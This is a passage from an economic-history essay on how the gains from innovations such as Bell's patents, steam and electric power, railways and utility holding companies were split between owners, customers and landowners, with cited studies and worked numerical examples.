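Most of the increase in citations came from newcomers. Individual inventors and companies with few patents, all of whom had started patenting less than ten years earlier, cited Bell's patents 32 per cent more often. Everyone else cited them about 6 per cent more. This fits the old licensing terms, since small firms had few patents to offer in exchange for a better rate. Bell already shared patents with General Electric, RCA, Westinghouse and ITT, so the decree gave them nothing new, and they did not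 cite Bell's patents more often. That makes it less likely that citations rose simply because Bell's fields were becoming more popular.

The study tracks citations, so it shows who built on Bell's work but not how much they earned from it. Watzinger and colleagues value the additional patents at up to $5.7 billion, but this assumes that none of those inventions would have been made without the decree.

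Bell built on its own patents slightly less than before, but Bell Labs kept growing, from 10,000 staff in 1955 to 15,000 in 1965. Bell had unusual reasons to keep investing. Regulators set its prices to give it a certain return on its capital, and its income came from telephone service. Boulton and Watt, however, depended on royalties in Cornwall, so a firm like theirs might well have stopped inventing if it had lost its patents.

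### Licensing the transistor

Bell had already made its most important invention, the transistor, available to other companies. Three physicists at Bell Labs invented it in 1947. Transistors switch and amplify electric current, and modern computer chips contain billions of them. In 1952, during the lawsuit, Bell offered every company a licence for a $25,000 advance on royalties. It also held a nine-day conference on how transistors worked and how to make them. More than 30 companies bought licences. Sony, then a small and struggling firm, took one in 1953 and later sold more than 1.5 million of one model of pocket radio.

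*Fostering the Diffusion of General Purpose Technologies* (Nagler, Schnitzer and Watzinger, 2021) compares transistor patents with similar patents from other companies and finds a jump in follow-on inventions after 1952, including many in other technical fields. The companies that attended the conference had the largest increase relative to their earlier output, but most of the additional inventions came from people who had not attended. A later cut in royalties brought no further increase. Bell's royalties were already modest by then, so this doesn't show what would have happened if Bell had asked for a third of the savings, as Watt did.

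### Where free patents did not help

The government had sued Bell to open up the market for telephone equipment, but the free patents had no measurable effect in that market. About 42 per cent of the patents were for telephone and telegraph equipment, yet almost all the additional citations came from other industries, such as measuring instruments, audio equipment and motor vehicles.

Watzinger and colleagues attribute this to Bell's control of the customers. Anyone could now use Bell's designs without paying, but Bell's telephone companies kept buying from Western Electric, which made over 90 per cent of the country's telephone equipment. They also refused to connect telephones made by anyone else. A witness told Congress that permission to use a patent was useless "if there is no market in which you can sell the product". In other industries, Bell had supplied only the technology, so a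 company with a free licence could sell its products to whoever wanted them. Other equipment makers continued to complain that Bell was shutting them out, and in 1974 the government sued again, in the case that led to Bell's break-up in the 1980s.

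## The fixed cost of power: steam engines against electric motors

After Watt's patent expired in 1800, nobody had to pay a royalty for a separate condenser, but a factory still had to buy a steam engine, find room for it, and pay an engineer and a fireman. These costs hardly depended on how much the factory made, so they hurt small factories much more than large ones. Electric motors removed most of these costs for factories that bought their current from a power station.

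Scale bias is the degree to which a technology helps large firms more than small ones. Reichardt (2025), in *Scale-Biased Technical Change and Inequality*, argues that steam power helped large firms and made their owners richer relative to everyone else, while electric power helped small firms and narrowed that gap.

### What an engine cost to run

In 1874 a 50-horsepower steam engine and boiler, about the average size in American factories, cost $5,331, more than 13 years' wages for an unskilled worker. Each year the owner also paid about $1,050 for an engineer and firemen and $250 for oil and repairs, and had to set aside $80 to replace the engine after 30 years. The yearly total came to $1,378, or the wages of three to four unskilled workers, not counting coal. An electric motor of the same size cost about 2 per cent of one worker's yearly wage, nearly 200 times less.

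This comparison leaves out coal, which added about $1,200 a year to the engine's costs, and current, which made up almost the whole cost of running a motor. Reichardt also leaves out interest on the purchase price. Adding it at 5 per cent would cut the ratio from nearly 200 to roughly 80, which is still very large. Motors therefore let a factory pay for power mostly as it used it, but they did not make power 200 times cheaper.

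The table gives the yearly cost of one horsepower from machines of different sizes. The steam figures are in 1874 US dollars and the motor figures in 1925 British pounds, so the two can be compared only by how they change from row to row.

| Size of machine | Steam, before coal | Steam, with coal | Motor, before current | Motor, with current |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 horsepower | $130 | $176 | £0.19 | £19 |
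| 10 horsepower | $68 | $109 | £0.12 | £19 |
| 50 horsepower | $28 | $52 | £0.06 | £18 |
| 100 horsepower | $17 | $36 | £0.04 | £17 |

A factory paid nearly five times as much per horsepower with a 5-horsepower steam engine as with a 100-horsepower one. With electric motors, the difference was only about 12 per cent.

Power could affect the size of firms even though it was a small expense on average, because steam engines were a heavier expense for small workshops. *Gains from Factory Electrification* (Damron, 2025) cites an estimate that energy made up only 0.5 to 3 per cent of production costs. But if every worker needs one horsepower, a workshop with ten unskilled workers would spend $682 a year on its engine before coal, or 17 per cent of its wage bill. A factory with 500 workers would spend $3,641, or less than 2 per cent.

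Factories could also generate their own electricity, but they usually did so with a steam engine and so again had the fixed costs of steam. Reichardt therefore counts only purchased current as electric power and treats self-generated current as steam. By 1929 American factories of all sizes used motors at similar rates, but small ones tended to buy all their current and large ones were more likely to generate some.

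### Why a high fixed cost leaves fewer owners

In Reichardt's model, each person chooses between working for a wage and trying to run a firm. People find out how good they are at running a firm only after they have given up the wage, and the worst of them never open for business. The rest choose a technology. Each technology has a marginal cost, which is the labour needed to make one more unit, and a fixed cost, which is the same however much the firm makes. An owner's profit is

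π = (Y / σ) × (ρψ / aw)^(σ − 1) − k

Here Y is the economy's total output, w is the wage and ψ is the owner's productivity. The technology's marginal cost is a, and its fixed cost is k. The number σ measures how readily customers switch from one firm's product to another's, and ρ is (σ − 1)/σ.

The part before the minus sign is what the owner earns before paying the fixed cost. A lower marginal cost raises these earnings by the same percentage for every owner, so owners who already earn a lot gain the most money. If σ is 4, an engine that cuts labour per unit by a fifth roughly doubles these earnings.

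Suppose three owners use waterwheels with a fixed cost of 10 and earn 200, 40 and 12 before paying it. Their profits are 190, 30 and 2. A steam engine would double their earnings but has a fixed cost of 60. The largest owner's profit would rise to 340 with an engine, so she buys one. The middle owner's profit would fall to 20, so he keeps the wheel.

The largest owner then expands, taking customers from the others and pushing up wages. If this cuts everyone's earnings before fixed costs by a fifth, the largest owner still makes a profit of 260. The middle owner makes 22, and the smallest can no longer cover the cost of the wheel and closes. The largest owner's share of all profits rises from 86 to 92 per cent.

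The number of people who work for wages stays the same in the model, so fewer firms means more workers in each. People keep trying to run firms until the average profit, multiplied by the chance of staying in business, equals the wage. Successful owners therefore make five times the wage on average if one in five people who try succeeds, and ten times the wage if only one in ten does. A technology with a lower fixed cost than any existing one, such as a motor running on purchased current, has the opposite effect, because small owners can enter and take some of the largest owners' profits.

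The model assumes that wages and profits each take a constant share of national income, whatever technology firms use. It can therefore show profits moving from one owner to another, but not owners as a group gaining at the expense of workers.

### Coal states and river states

Large factories were more likely to buy steam engines, so comparing factories with and without engines would not show the effect of steam. Reichardt uses differences in natural resources that made one kind of power cheaper in some American states than in others. The measure for steam is how much coal lay near each county, with distant coal discounted by transport costs in 1830, before the railways. The measure for electricity is how much power a state's rivers could generate, including at undeveloped sites. Coal-rich states were neither more nor less likely to have good rivers, so the two effects can be separated.

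The data come from census tables by industry and state from 1850 to 1947. The census counted establishments, meaning single factories or workshops. From 1850 onward, establishments in states with plenty of coal grew relative to those elsewhere. Establishments in states with good rivers followed the same trend as others until 1900, then became relatively smaller.

Reichardt estimates that 1 per cent more steam power per worker raised the average number of workers in an establishment by 1.1 per cent, and that 1 per cent more purchased electricity lowered it by 0.4 per cent. At those rates, an establishment of 100 workers would grow to 111 with 10 per cent more steam power and shrink to 96 with 10 per cent more purchased electricity. The steam estimate is imprecise, with a margin of error from about 0.2 to 1.9 per cent.

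The ratio of average profits to average wages moved in much the same way, rising by 1.1 per cent with steam and falling by 0.5 per cent with electricity. This ratio is a good guide to differences in wealth. In the 1870 census, factory owners were on average 16 times as wealthy as workers, and the gap was wider in industries and states where the ratio was higher.

Two checks support these results. First, coal had no effect on the size of establishments in industries that used little power, and rivers had none in industries that bought little electricity. Second, rivers elsewhere in the state affected the size of a city's factories more than rivers near the city did. This suggests that the rivers mattered because they generated electricity, which power lines can carry over long distances, rather than because they turned waterwheels, which have to be on the river.

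The evidence has some weak points. Coal also heated furnaces and kilns. Industries that used little mechanical power probably burned less coal for heat too, so the check on those industries doesn't rule out an effect through furnaces. The profit figures include the money owners needed to pay for their machinery. The census counts a company with ten small electrified factories as ten small establishments, although its owner might have grown richer. This last problem matters most for the electric period, because many American companies merged around 1900.

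### Dutch fortunes

To measure owners' wealth directly, Reichardt used Dutch inheritance tax records from five provinces with about half the country's population. More than a million people died there between the late 1870s and 1927. Software read the handwritten forms, which listed assets, debts and net worth, so checking that assets minus debts equaled net worth could reveal most misreadings. The forms give the wealth of 380,131 people. The tax applied only to estates above a certain value, so the study measures inequality among roughly the richest fifth of those who died.

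Towns that used more steam became more unequal. Where steam-powered establishments employed a share of manufacturing workers 20 percentage points higher, the share of wealth held by the richest 1 per cent rose by about 4 points more between the 1880s and the 1920s. On average, the richest 1 per cent held 21 per cent of wealth. In towns that used more purchased electricity, their share fell relative to other towns.

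The Dutch census first recorded power use by town in 1930, after the last of these deaths. Some towns might have used more steam because their factory owners were already rich enough to buy the engines. To test this, Reichardt predicts each town's power use from its industries in 1816, long before steam was common, and finds the same pattern. Wealth is therefore unlikely to have caused the use of steam, though fortunes in old textile towns could have grown for other reasons.

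The result for electricity is less convincing. Factories bought little electricity until about 1900, so buying it had little time to affect the wealth of people who died by 1927. Towns that bought most of their power in 1930 also tended to have industries such as printing, which used hardly any steam. Their wealth may have become more equal than other towns' mostly because they had used little steam.

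Enschede, a textile city near the German border, was one of the heaviest users of steam in the country. The gap between the richest 1 per cent and everyone else widened there, and almost all of the increase came from textile factory owners. When Reichardt removed 22 families that a history of the region's textile barons identifies as the leading owners, inequality among everyone else did not rise. Removing the families that turned out to be the most successful would reduce inequality in almost any town, but the result still shows that the new fortunes belonged to the mill owners, not to well-paid managers or engineers.

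### Electricity in industries with large firms

Other research on American factories suggests that the effect of electricity depended on how large firms already were. *Powering Up Productivity* (Fiszbein, Lafortune and colleagues, 2020) studies industries in large urban counties between 1890 and 1940. Industries that had always needed a lot of power had the most to gain from cheap electricity, and early power companies could not send it far. The paper therefore tests whether these industries pulled further ahead of others in counties within 70 kilometres of a hydroelectric plant.

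Near power plants, output per worker quickly rose more in industries that used a lot of power than in those that used little. It had grown 4 per cent more by 1900 and 11 per cent more by 1920.

Where the average firm had been small in 1890, output and employment grew a lot and the number of firms rose. Where firms had been large, output per worker grew quickly, but total output and employment grew much less and the number of firms fell. Fiszbein and colleagues think large firms faced less competition, so they kept more of the savings instead of cutting prices. The same reasoning applies in the cotton mill example, where competition passes the savings on to people who buy cloth. This explanation is plausible, but the census did not record the quantities firms sold, so the researchers could not measure profit margins directly.

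Concrete may be an extreme case. Morin found that cheaper electricity led American concrete companies to employ fewer people during the Great Depression but did not increase their output. There is little sign that their customers gained much.

These results don't fit easily with Reichardt's. Fiszbein and colleagues found no reliable change in the number of establishments across all industries, but a technology that helps small firms should increase it. This may be because their data cover only large cities and so miss any small factories that opened in smaller towns. Another possible reason is that the average decline of 0.4 per cent combines industries that split into smaller firms with industries that became more concentrated.

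Damron examined factories in North Carolina, including 714 cotton mills. Between 1905 and 1926, the share of the state's cotton mills that used electricity rose from 5 to 83 per cent. Factories that electrified increased their output and productivity, and their average wages rose, especially for the best-paid workers, but their labour share fell. Fiszbein and colleagues also found a fall in the labour share, though it is statistically clear only for 1920.

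Reichardt's model assumes a constant labour share, so it can't produce this result. Electricity may have narrowed the gap between large and small owners while giving owners as a group a larger share of income. Some of that share paid for new machinery, so it was not all profit.

Damron also found that corporations were more likely to electrify than partnerships or individual owners, probably because they could raise money more easily. A motor was cheap, but a factory built around belts and shafts needed new equipment and often a new layout, so the fixed cost of electrifying it was higher than the price of the motor.

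### Mills that stayed with water

Steam was slow to replace water power, even where it was the better choice for a new mill. In *Gaining Steam*, Hornbeck, Hsu and colleagues (2025) digitised 80,000 American census records of flour and lumber mills from 1850 to 1880. New mills were four times as likely to use steam as existing mills that had started with water.

A miller who switched from water to steam had to abandon a dam, a millpond and a wheel that nobody else would buy. Hornbeck and colleagues estimate that switching cost a mill about two months' revenue, and that the lost waterworks made up about 90 per cent of this cost.

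Water power remained in use even though only 2 per cent of the mills operating in 1880 had existed in 1850. Many small new mills chose water because it had a lower fixed cost. Some later grew large enough to benefit from steam, but they did not want to abandon their waterworks.

In the study's model, steam left existing millers worse off, because they lost more to competition from new steam mills than they gained from being able to switch to steam themselves. People who lived far from good rivers probably gained. In the 1850s, counties with water power one standard deviation weaker had 22 per cent more growth in the number of mills and 21 per cent more growth in mill revenue.

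Because the number of mills and their total revenue grew at almost the same rate, the average mill in these counties did not become much larger. This differs from Reichardt's finding that steam led to larger establishments, although steam mills were larger than water mills on average. The likely reason is that flour and lumber were expensive to transport. Places with poor rivers had too few mills before steam, and steam let millers open new ones close to their customers.

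Hornbeck and colleagues also simulated a new technology with a lower fixed cost than water power and a higher marginal cost. It spread quickly because small new mills chose it from the start, even though switching was as expensive as before. Purchased electricity had a similar cost structure, and electricity's share of the power used in American manufacturing rose from about 10 per cent in 1900 to 80 per cent in 1930. But Damron found that water-powered factories in North Carolina electrified more slowly than steam-powered ones. Being near a hydroelectric plant made a factory more likely to electrify, but only within about 30 kilometres. Factories further away needed a larger electric grid.

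## Railways and electricity grids

Railways and power lines cost a lot to build, but carrying one more load on an existing line costs little. One line is therefore cheaper than two. Railway owners often kept surprisingly little of the gains, although we might expect the owner of the only line in a district to collect most of them, like the owner of the bottleneck in the cotton-mill example.

Suppose a railway between two towns costs 1,000 a year in interest and maintenance, however many trains run, and each load costs another 1 to carry. With 1,000 loads a year, the average cost is 2 a load. If a rival builds a parallel line and takes half the traffic, each line carries 500 loads at an average cost of 3. Economists call this kind of business a natural monopoly, because one company can serve the whole market more cheaply than two.

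Once both lines exist, however, neither company can get its money back by leaving. Each would rather carry a load for 1.50 than lose it, because the load adds only 1 to its costs. If the two compete for every load, the price can fall far below 3, and neither company recovers the cost of building its line. The same railway could face rivals in the cities at either end of its line and none at the small stations in between.

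### What British railway owners earned

Mitchell, Chambers and Crafts (2009), in *How Good Was the Profitability of British Railways, 1870-1912?*, studied 15 companies that ran about three quarters of Britain's route miles. They subtracted each company's running costs from its traffic revenue and divided the result by everything the company had spent on its lines and trains.

Companies' published figures are misleading because many companies raised the face value of their shares and bonds without raising any money. In 1897–98 the Midland Railway increased its stated capital from £100 million to £168 million, but less than £5 million of the increase was new investment. Around 1902 it earned about 2.4 per cent a year on its stated capital, but about 4.5 per cent on the money it had spent.

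The 15 companies together earned 5.6 per cent in the early 1870s and about 4.5 per cent in the early 1900s. Mitchell and colleagues compare this with the cost of capital, the return investors would have wanted for taking the same risk. They take 2.5 per cent as the return on a safe investment and add 1.5 points for railway debt and 4 points for shares. Debt made up about 30 per cent of the companies' capital, so the cost of capital was 0.3 × 4 + 0.7 × 6.5, or 5.75 per cent. After the mid-1870s only the Taff Vale, a small railway in the Welsh coalfield, earned that much.

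The 4 points for shares are an assumption. With 3 points, the cost of capital would be about 5 per cent, and the companies as a group would have covered it until about 1890 but not afterwards.

Shareholders felt the decline late because investors kept paying high prices for railway shares while dividends fell. After inflation, ordinary railway shares returned 6.7 per cent a year from 1870 to 1897 and 0.1 per cent a year from 1898 to 1913. Investments in other sectors returned about 6.2 per cent a year in the later period. The London, Chatham and Dover Railway paid no ordinary dividend in any year.

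Overbuilding was one reason the railway companies' returns fell. Between 1870 and 1912 their cumulative spending on their lines rose from £362 million to £844 million, while their yearly net revenue rose from £19.6 million to £39.1 million. The extra spending therefore earned about 4 per cent a year. The Manchester, Sheffield and Lincolnshire Railway extended its main line to London, renamed itself the Great Central, and stopped paying dividends on its ordinary shares.

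Poor management also reduced the returns of British railways. Crafts, Leunig and Mulatu (2010), in *Were British Railway Companies Well-Managed in the Early Twentieth Century?*, compared each company's costs with the lowest it could have achieved given its traffic and the prices it paid. Around 1900 the typical company spent about 10 per cent too much. Without that waste, the railways would have earned a return of 5.74 per cent, almost exactly the cost of capital, instead of 4.40. Crafts and colleagues blame weak competition and weak regulation, which let managers relax. Some of the potential gains from railways were therefore lost to waste.

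By 1910–12 the typical company had cut the excess to 2.6 per cent, but profits barely recovered. The railways' input prices were rising, and the government had stopped them from raising freight charges since the mid-1890s. The Railways Act of 1921 merged the companies into larger groups and required them to give customers 80 per cent of any income above a standard level through lower charges.

### What passengers saved

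Passengers did much better. In *Time is Money*, Leunig (2006) estimated their gains in England and Wales by considering how they would have travelled without trains. First-class passengers would have hired a private carriage for about 10 old pence a mile (240 made a pound), and second-class passengers would have paid 4 pence a mile to ride inside a stagecoach. Leunig argues that third-class passengers would have walked. A railway director told Parliament in 1840 that his third-class passengers had previously had to walk or ride on carriers' carts.

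In 1865 the train saved a third-class passenger about 21 minutes a mile compared with walking. Leunig values that time at the passenger's wage of 6.5 pence an hour, or about 2.3 pence a mile. The fare was 1 penny a mile, so the passenger gained about 1.3 pence a mile, while the company had to cover all its costs from the fare.

By 1912 fares had fallen by about half, and passengers were saving 5 billion hours a year. Leunig puts the value of the time and money saved at 14 per cent of national income. That figure assumes that people would have made the same journeys without trains, though many would have stayed at home. Allowing for this, he estimates the consumer surplus at 6 per cent. Wealthier passengers received almost all the gains in the 1840s, but by the mid-1890s third-class passengers received about half.

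This method shows which passengers gained, but not whether they kept the gains. If a train let a clerk live further from work, landlords near the station could charge more rent. The method also becomes less reliable over time, because by 1912 some third-class passengers could have afforded a coach or a bicycle.

Mitchell and colleagues combined Leunig's work with an estimate for freight. In 1890 customers saved £141.4 million, and the companies earned £31.5 million on the £603.8 million they had spent. Together these gains were a return of 28.6 per cent a year, of which the owners received 5.2 percentage points, or about 18 per cent of the total. Nordhaus's estimate of 2 per cent for innovators is not directly comparable, because he counted only profits above a normal return. The railway owners had none by that measure, since their return was below the 5.75 per cent cost of capital.

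### American farmland

Land cannot move, so its price can show how much a place gains from a railway. *Railroads and American Economic Growth* (Donaldson and Hornbeck, 2013) used farmland prices to test Fogel's claim that railways added little to the American economy. Fogel had estimated that, without railways, American farming's losses in 1890 would have been at most 2.7 per cent of national income, partly because transport by river and canal was almost as cheap on the main routes.

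A new railway line also affects places it does not reach, so comparing counties with and without railways would give the wrong answer. Donaldson and Hornbeck instead measured each county's market access, which is higher when a county can ship goods cheaply to other counties with many people. They calculated the cheapest route between every pair of counties by rail, water and wagon.

Between 1870 and 1890 a 10 per cent rise in market access raised the value of a county's farmland by about 11 per cent. The result is much the same using only changes in access to distant markets, which are less likely to reflect railways being built in counties that were about to prosper anyway.

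Donaldson and Hornbeck estimated that without railways, farmland in 1890 would have been worth 64 per cent less, an annual loss equal to 3.4 per cent of national income. More canals would have made up only 13 per cent of the loss, and better country roads about 20 per cent. Farmers therefore had poor substitutes, and the railways could in principle have charged them much more. Since the gains appeared in land prices, landowners must have received a large part of them.

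The method attributes the gains to land because it assumes that workers move until no county offers them a better life than another. Hornbeck and Rotemberg (2024) show in *Growth Off the Rails* that the estimated effect on workers depends on what is assumed about immigration. If immigrants would have stayed away from an America without railways, workers neither gain nor lose from the railways, by assumption. If the population would have been the same size, removing the railways leaves workers about a third worse off.

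Hornbeck and Rotemberg also estimate that the railway companies received 7 per cent of the gains. In 1890 the companies earned $285 million, or 3.5 per cent of the cost of their lines, equipment and land. Farmland gained $414 million, and the rest of the economy gained about $3.2 billion. The gains to the rest of the economy were so large because many businesses had been smaller than was worthwhile, perhaps for lack of credit, and better access to markets led them to expand.

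The $3.2 billion estimate is based on the assumption that the American population would have been 66 per cent smaller without railways. If the population had stayed the same size, the estimate would be about $660 million. With the other amounts unchanged, the companies' share would be about 21 per cent, close to the British figure.

### Unequal freight rates

What customers paid varied widely around these averages. The Wabash railway charged 15 cents per 100 pounds to carry goods to New York from Peoria, Illinois, and 25 cents from Gilman, which was 86 miles closer. Rates like these were common because large towns often had competing railways or a river, while a small town might have a single line. Large customers could also demand secret discounts. Standard Oil, which could offer steady trainloads of oil, got rebates that smaller refiners could not get.

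Farmers and small merchants hated this, but it did not always cost them money. Suppose half of the 1,000 loads on our railway come from a city where a river boat charges a little over 1.50, and the other half come from farm towns with no alternative. If the railway charges the city 1.50, it can cover its costs by charging the farm towns 2.50. If it has to charge everyone the same price, the city's goods go by river, and the railway has to charge the farm towns 3 to cover its costs. Without a limit on its prices, the railway might charge the farm towns far more than 2.50.

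In 1886 the Supreme Court ruled in the Wabash case that states could not regulate rates for journeys that crossed state lines. Congress passed the Interstate Commerce Act the next year. The act required rates to be reasonable, banned rebates, and forbade railways to charge more for a short journey than for a longer one on the same line under similar conditions. It also banned pools, in which rival railways agreed to share traffic, so it protected customers from cartels as well as from local monopolies.

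The Act set up the Interstate Commerce Commission to enforce these rules, but in 1897 the Supreme Court held that the commission had no power to set rates. Congress gave it that power in 1906. Federal regulation therefore can't explain much of the 3.5 per cent return in 1890. Rival lines and overbuilding are more likely reasons.

### Filling a power station

In the 1880s many large buildings made their own electricity in the basement. Thomas Edison thought that large central stations could do it more cheaply. Cudahy and Henderson (2005) describe in *From Insull to Enron* how his former secretary, Samuel Insull, built a business on this idea in Chicago. In 1892 Insull became president of Chicago Edison, one of about thirty power companies in the city.

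A power station has to be large enough to meet demand at the busiest moment of the day. Suppose a generator costs $28 a day in interest and upkeep, and offices use all of its 100 kilowatts for lighting for four hours every evening. The company sells 400 kilowatt-hours a day, at a fixed cost of 7 cents each. If a factory also uses 100 kilowatts for ten hours in the daytime, the company sells 1,400 kilowatt-hours a day from the same generator, and the fixed cost falls to 2 cents each.

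Insull therefore looked for customers who used power at different times. An English power manager, Arthur Wright, showed him a meter that recorded a customer's highest demand as well as total use. Chicago Edison began charging separately for the two, so customers who used power steadily paid less per kilowatt-hour. It also signed long contracts with large businesses in the city centre at "ridiculously low" prices. These businesses could have made their own power, which limited what Chicago Edison could charge. Lower prices brought more customers, whose demand justified larger generators that produced power more cheaply. American households paid about 16 cents per kilowatt-hour in 1902 and about 6 cents in 1930, although other prices had roughly doubled.

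Insull also bought out competitors, including the two largest by early 1893. Some years later, Chicago politicians gave a fifty-year franchise to a new company, Commonwealth Electric, in the hope that Insull would pay to stop it. They then discovered that he had bought exclusive rights to the equipment of every American manufacturer. Commonwealth could not build anything without his consent, and he bought the company for $50,000. Its owners had held a legal right to supply the city but lacked the complementary asset they needed to use it, which was access to equipment.

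### Regulated monopolies

In 1898 Insull proposed to the industry's national association that states should regulate power companies. Each company would have the only franchise in its area, the state would limit its prices to cost plus a reasonable profit, and the public could buy it out at fair value. Insull said competition "frightens the investor", which made borrowing expensive. He had also seen a Chicago streetcar owner struggle to sell long-term bonds because his franchises from the city kept coming up for renewal. He did not trust local politicians to own power companies.

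Most of his colleagues were unconvinced at first, but Wisconsin set up a utility commission in 1907 and many other states followed. Commissions typically allowed a company to recover its running costs and earn a fair return on its capital. For example, a company with $10 million of capital, $1 million of running costs and a permitted return of 7 per cent could charge its customers $1.7 million a year.

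Some towns supplied their own electricity instead. These municipal systems were numerous but mostly small, and in the 1920s they generated only about 5% of the country's power.

### How holding companies worked

A holding company owns shares in other companies. In the 1920s promoters used holding companies to control many utilities with very little money. Suppose a utility with $100 million of assets raises half its money from bonds, a quarter from preferred shares, which pay a fixed dividend and carry no vote, and a quarter from ordinary shares with votes. Anyone who buys just over half of the ordinary shares, for about $12.5 million, controls the utility. If a holding company buys them and raises the $12.5 million in the same way, controlling the holding company takes about $1.6 million. If a second holding company does the same to the first, controlling all three companies takes about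 $0.2 million.

| Company | Assets ($ million) | Ordinary shares ($ million) | Cost of control ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility | 100 | 25 | 12.5 |
| Lower holding company | 12.5 | 3.1 | 1.6 |
| Top holding company | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

In this example, the promoter controls $100 million of assets with about $200,000. Real holding-company pyramids were almost as extreme. According to *The Regulation of Public-Utility Holding Companies* (1995), a staff report by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, five utility systems in 1931 were controlled by people whose ordinary shares were worth less than 1 per cent of the assets.

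Pyramids also magnified profits and losses. Suppose all three companies pay 5 per cent on bonds and 6 per cent on preferred shares. If the utility earns 7 per cent on its assets, its ordinary shares earn 12 per cent, those of the lower holding company 32 per cent, and those of the top one 112 per cent. If the utility's earnings fall to 5 per cent, the lower holding company has nothing left for its ordinary shareholders. The top company then has no income and cannot pay the interest on its bonds.

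In 1929–32, sixteen holding company systems generated 76 per cent of the electricity that private utilities produced, and three of them generated 45 per cent. The Federal Trade Commission studied the industry for seven years and published 101 volumes on it. It found that 151 companies had raised the stated value of their assets by a total of $1.4 billion. Holding companies also charged their own utilities for engineering and management, sometimes at a profit of more than 300 per cent of cost.

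These practices could weaken price regulation. If the utility in the earlier example paid its parent an extra $300,000 for services, it could ask the state to let it charge customers $2 million instead of $1.7 million. The profit would go to the holding company, which the state often could not regulate because the company operated in many states.

The Depression showed how risky the pyramids were. Fifty-three holding companies went bankrupt between 1929 and 1936. Insull's group collapsed in 1932, wiping out the holdings of 600,000 shareholders and 500,000 bondholders. Juries acquitted Insull in all his criminal trials.

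### The 1935 Act

The Public Utility Holding Company Act of 1935 required multistate holding companies to register with the SEC and get its approval to issue securities or buy utilities. The act's "death sentence" clause generally limited each company to a single connected system. The SEC had largely finished breaking up the holding companies by 1952.

Researchers disagree about whether this helped investors. *Organizational Form and Firm Performance* (Pérez-González, 2015) reports that more than 40 per cent of the utilities studied became independent and that independence made them more productive and profitable. *The Public Utility Pyramids* (Mahoney, 2012) finds that shares in both holding companies and their subsidiaries fell when the Act became more likely to pass, which suggests that the subsidiaries' outside shareholders had benefited from the pyramids.

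Both results could be right. Share prices in 1935 reflect what investors expected, and investors may have feared tighter regulation in general. Outside shareholders may also have gained from high electricity prices even while the parent company overcharged the utility. Neither result would mean that customers were better off under the pyramids.

Congress repealed the Act in 2005. The Congressional Research Service's *The Repeal of the Public Utility Holding Company Act of 1935* explains that holding companies must now give federal and state regulators access to their accounts.

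### Farms without power

In 1923 power companies supplied only 2.8 per cent of American farms, and in 1935 more than 90 per cent still had no service from them. Suppose a mile of power line costs $150 a year to finance and maintain. Fifty city households could cover this by paying $3 each, but three farms would have to pay $50 each. Private utilities mostly did not build such rural lines, because even a monopoly franchise did not make them profitable.

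President Roosevelt set up the Rural Electrification Administration in 1935. It made low-interest loans, mainly to cooperatives owned by their customers, so no separate owner could profit from being the only supplier. By the mid-1950s more than nine in ten farms had electricity. Rising farm incomes and the closure of many poor farms also raised this share.

### What limited the owners

Railway owners built so much track that they would probably have earned poor returns even without price controls. In Britain, regulation mattered more after 1900, when the companies had cut most of their waste but could not raise freight charges to cover higher costs.

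Power companies in cities like Chicago faced less of this problem because they bought out their rivals and then held exclusive franchises. Large customers could still make their own power, but households depended on regulators to limit prices. State commissions could cap a utility's prices but had little control over its parent company, so Congress had to pass a law to regulate parent companies. Public and cooperative ownership mattered most on farms, where power companies could make little profit.

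How much utility owners kept is harder to estimate than how much railway owners kept. The holding companies' inflated asset values distort the accounts, much as the Midland's did, and promoters could profit from service fees while ordinary shareholders lost everything.

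## Telephone networks and the right to connect

Households have no reason to care who else is on their electricity grid, but they do have reason to care who is on their telephone network, because a telephone line is useful only for reaching other people. A product has network effects if it becomes more useful to each customer as more people join. These effects can help one company dominate a market even if a bigger network is no cheaper to run per customer.

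Suppose a town has two telephone companies, one with 80 subscribers and one with 20, and their lines are not connected. Each subscriber of the larger company can call 79 people, and each subscriber of the smaller one can call 19. If the companies connect their lines, which is called interconnection, everyone can call 99 people. Each of the larger company's subscribers gains 20 contacts, and each of the smaller company's gains 80.

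Interconnection makes every customer better off, but it may not benefit the larger company. Before interconnection, a newcomer could reach 80 people through the larger company and 20 through the smaller. If each extra contact is worth 10 cents a year, the larger company could charge the newcomer $6 a year more than its rival. After interconnection, the newcomer can reach all 100 people through either company, so the larger company can no longer charge the extra $6.

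In 1907, a Bell representative argued to Missouri legislators that if the law forced Bell to connect its 6,000 subscribers to a rival's 1,001, each of the rival's customers could call 7,000 people instead of 1,000, without the rival spending anything (Mueller, *Universal Service*, 1997).

### Western Union and the Bell patents

Western Union dominated the American telegraph before the telephone existed. A local telegraph company that broke away from it lost its connection to other towns. In 1878 Western Union entered the telephone business with instruments invented by Thomas Edison and Elisha Gray, and Bell sued it for patent infringement. *Telephomania* (2014) describes their 1879 settlement as an agreement to divide the market for electrical communication. Western Union sold Bell its exchanges, the offices where operators connected calls, and left the telephone business for 17 years. Bell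 stayed out of telegraphy and paid Western Union 20 per cent of the rent it collected on telephones.

Bell licensed local companies to run exchanges and charged them $14 a year for each telephone, which cost about $4 to make. In small and medium-sized exchanges, this rent made up a quarter to a half of what subscribers paid. Bell enforced its patents strictly. When an Indiana farmer named John Crump bought telephones in Canada to talk to a tenant on the next farm, Bell's agents confiscated them.

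By 1894 Bell had only about a quarter of a million telephones, and 85 to 90 per cent of them were in businesses. Most of the gains had gone to Bell's shareholders and to businesses in large towns, and Western Union had received a share. Bell's contracts with the local companies let only Bell connect them to each other. A company that left after the patents expired would be cut off from the others, as in the telegraph business.

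### The independents

Bell's two basic patents expired in March 1893 and January 1894, according to Mises Wire. Independent companies quickly opened exchanges, mostly in small towns that Bell had ignored. The table gives Mueller's figures for the number of telephones, in millions.

| Date | Bell | Independents connected to Bell | Other independents | Other independents' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
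| Start of 1894 | 0.27 | – | 0.02 | 5% |
| End of 1902 | 1.32 | 0.08 | 0.97 | 41% |
| End of 1907 | 3.13 | 0.83 | 2.28 | 37% |

The average price of local service fell by more than half between 1894 and 1900. Bell cut the yearly rent on its telephones from $11.48 in 1893 to $2.18 in 1899. In Indianapolis, where Bell had 2,286 subscribers in 1898, the city let in a competitor on condition that it charged about half Bell's rates. By 1906 the competitor had 9,354 subscribers and Bell had 7,670, so a customer of either company could call at least three times as many people as a Bell customer could in 1898.

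An AT&T study in 1909 found 11.2 telephones per 100 people in cities with competition and 8.2 in cities without it. Competition may not explain the whole difference, since independent companies probably chose cities where more people wanted telephones.

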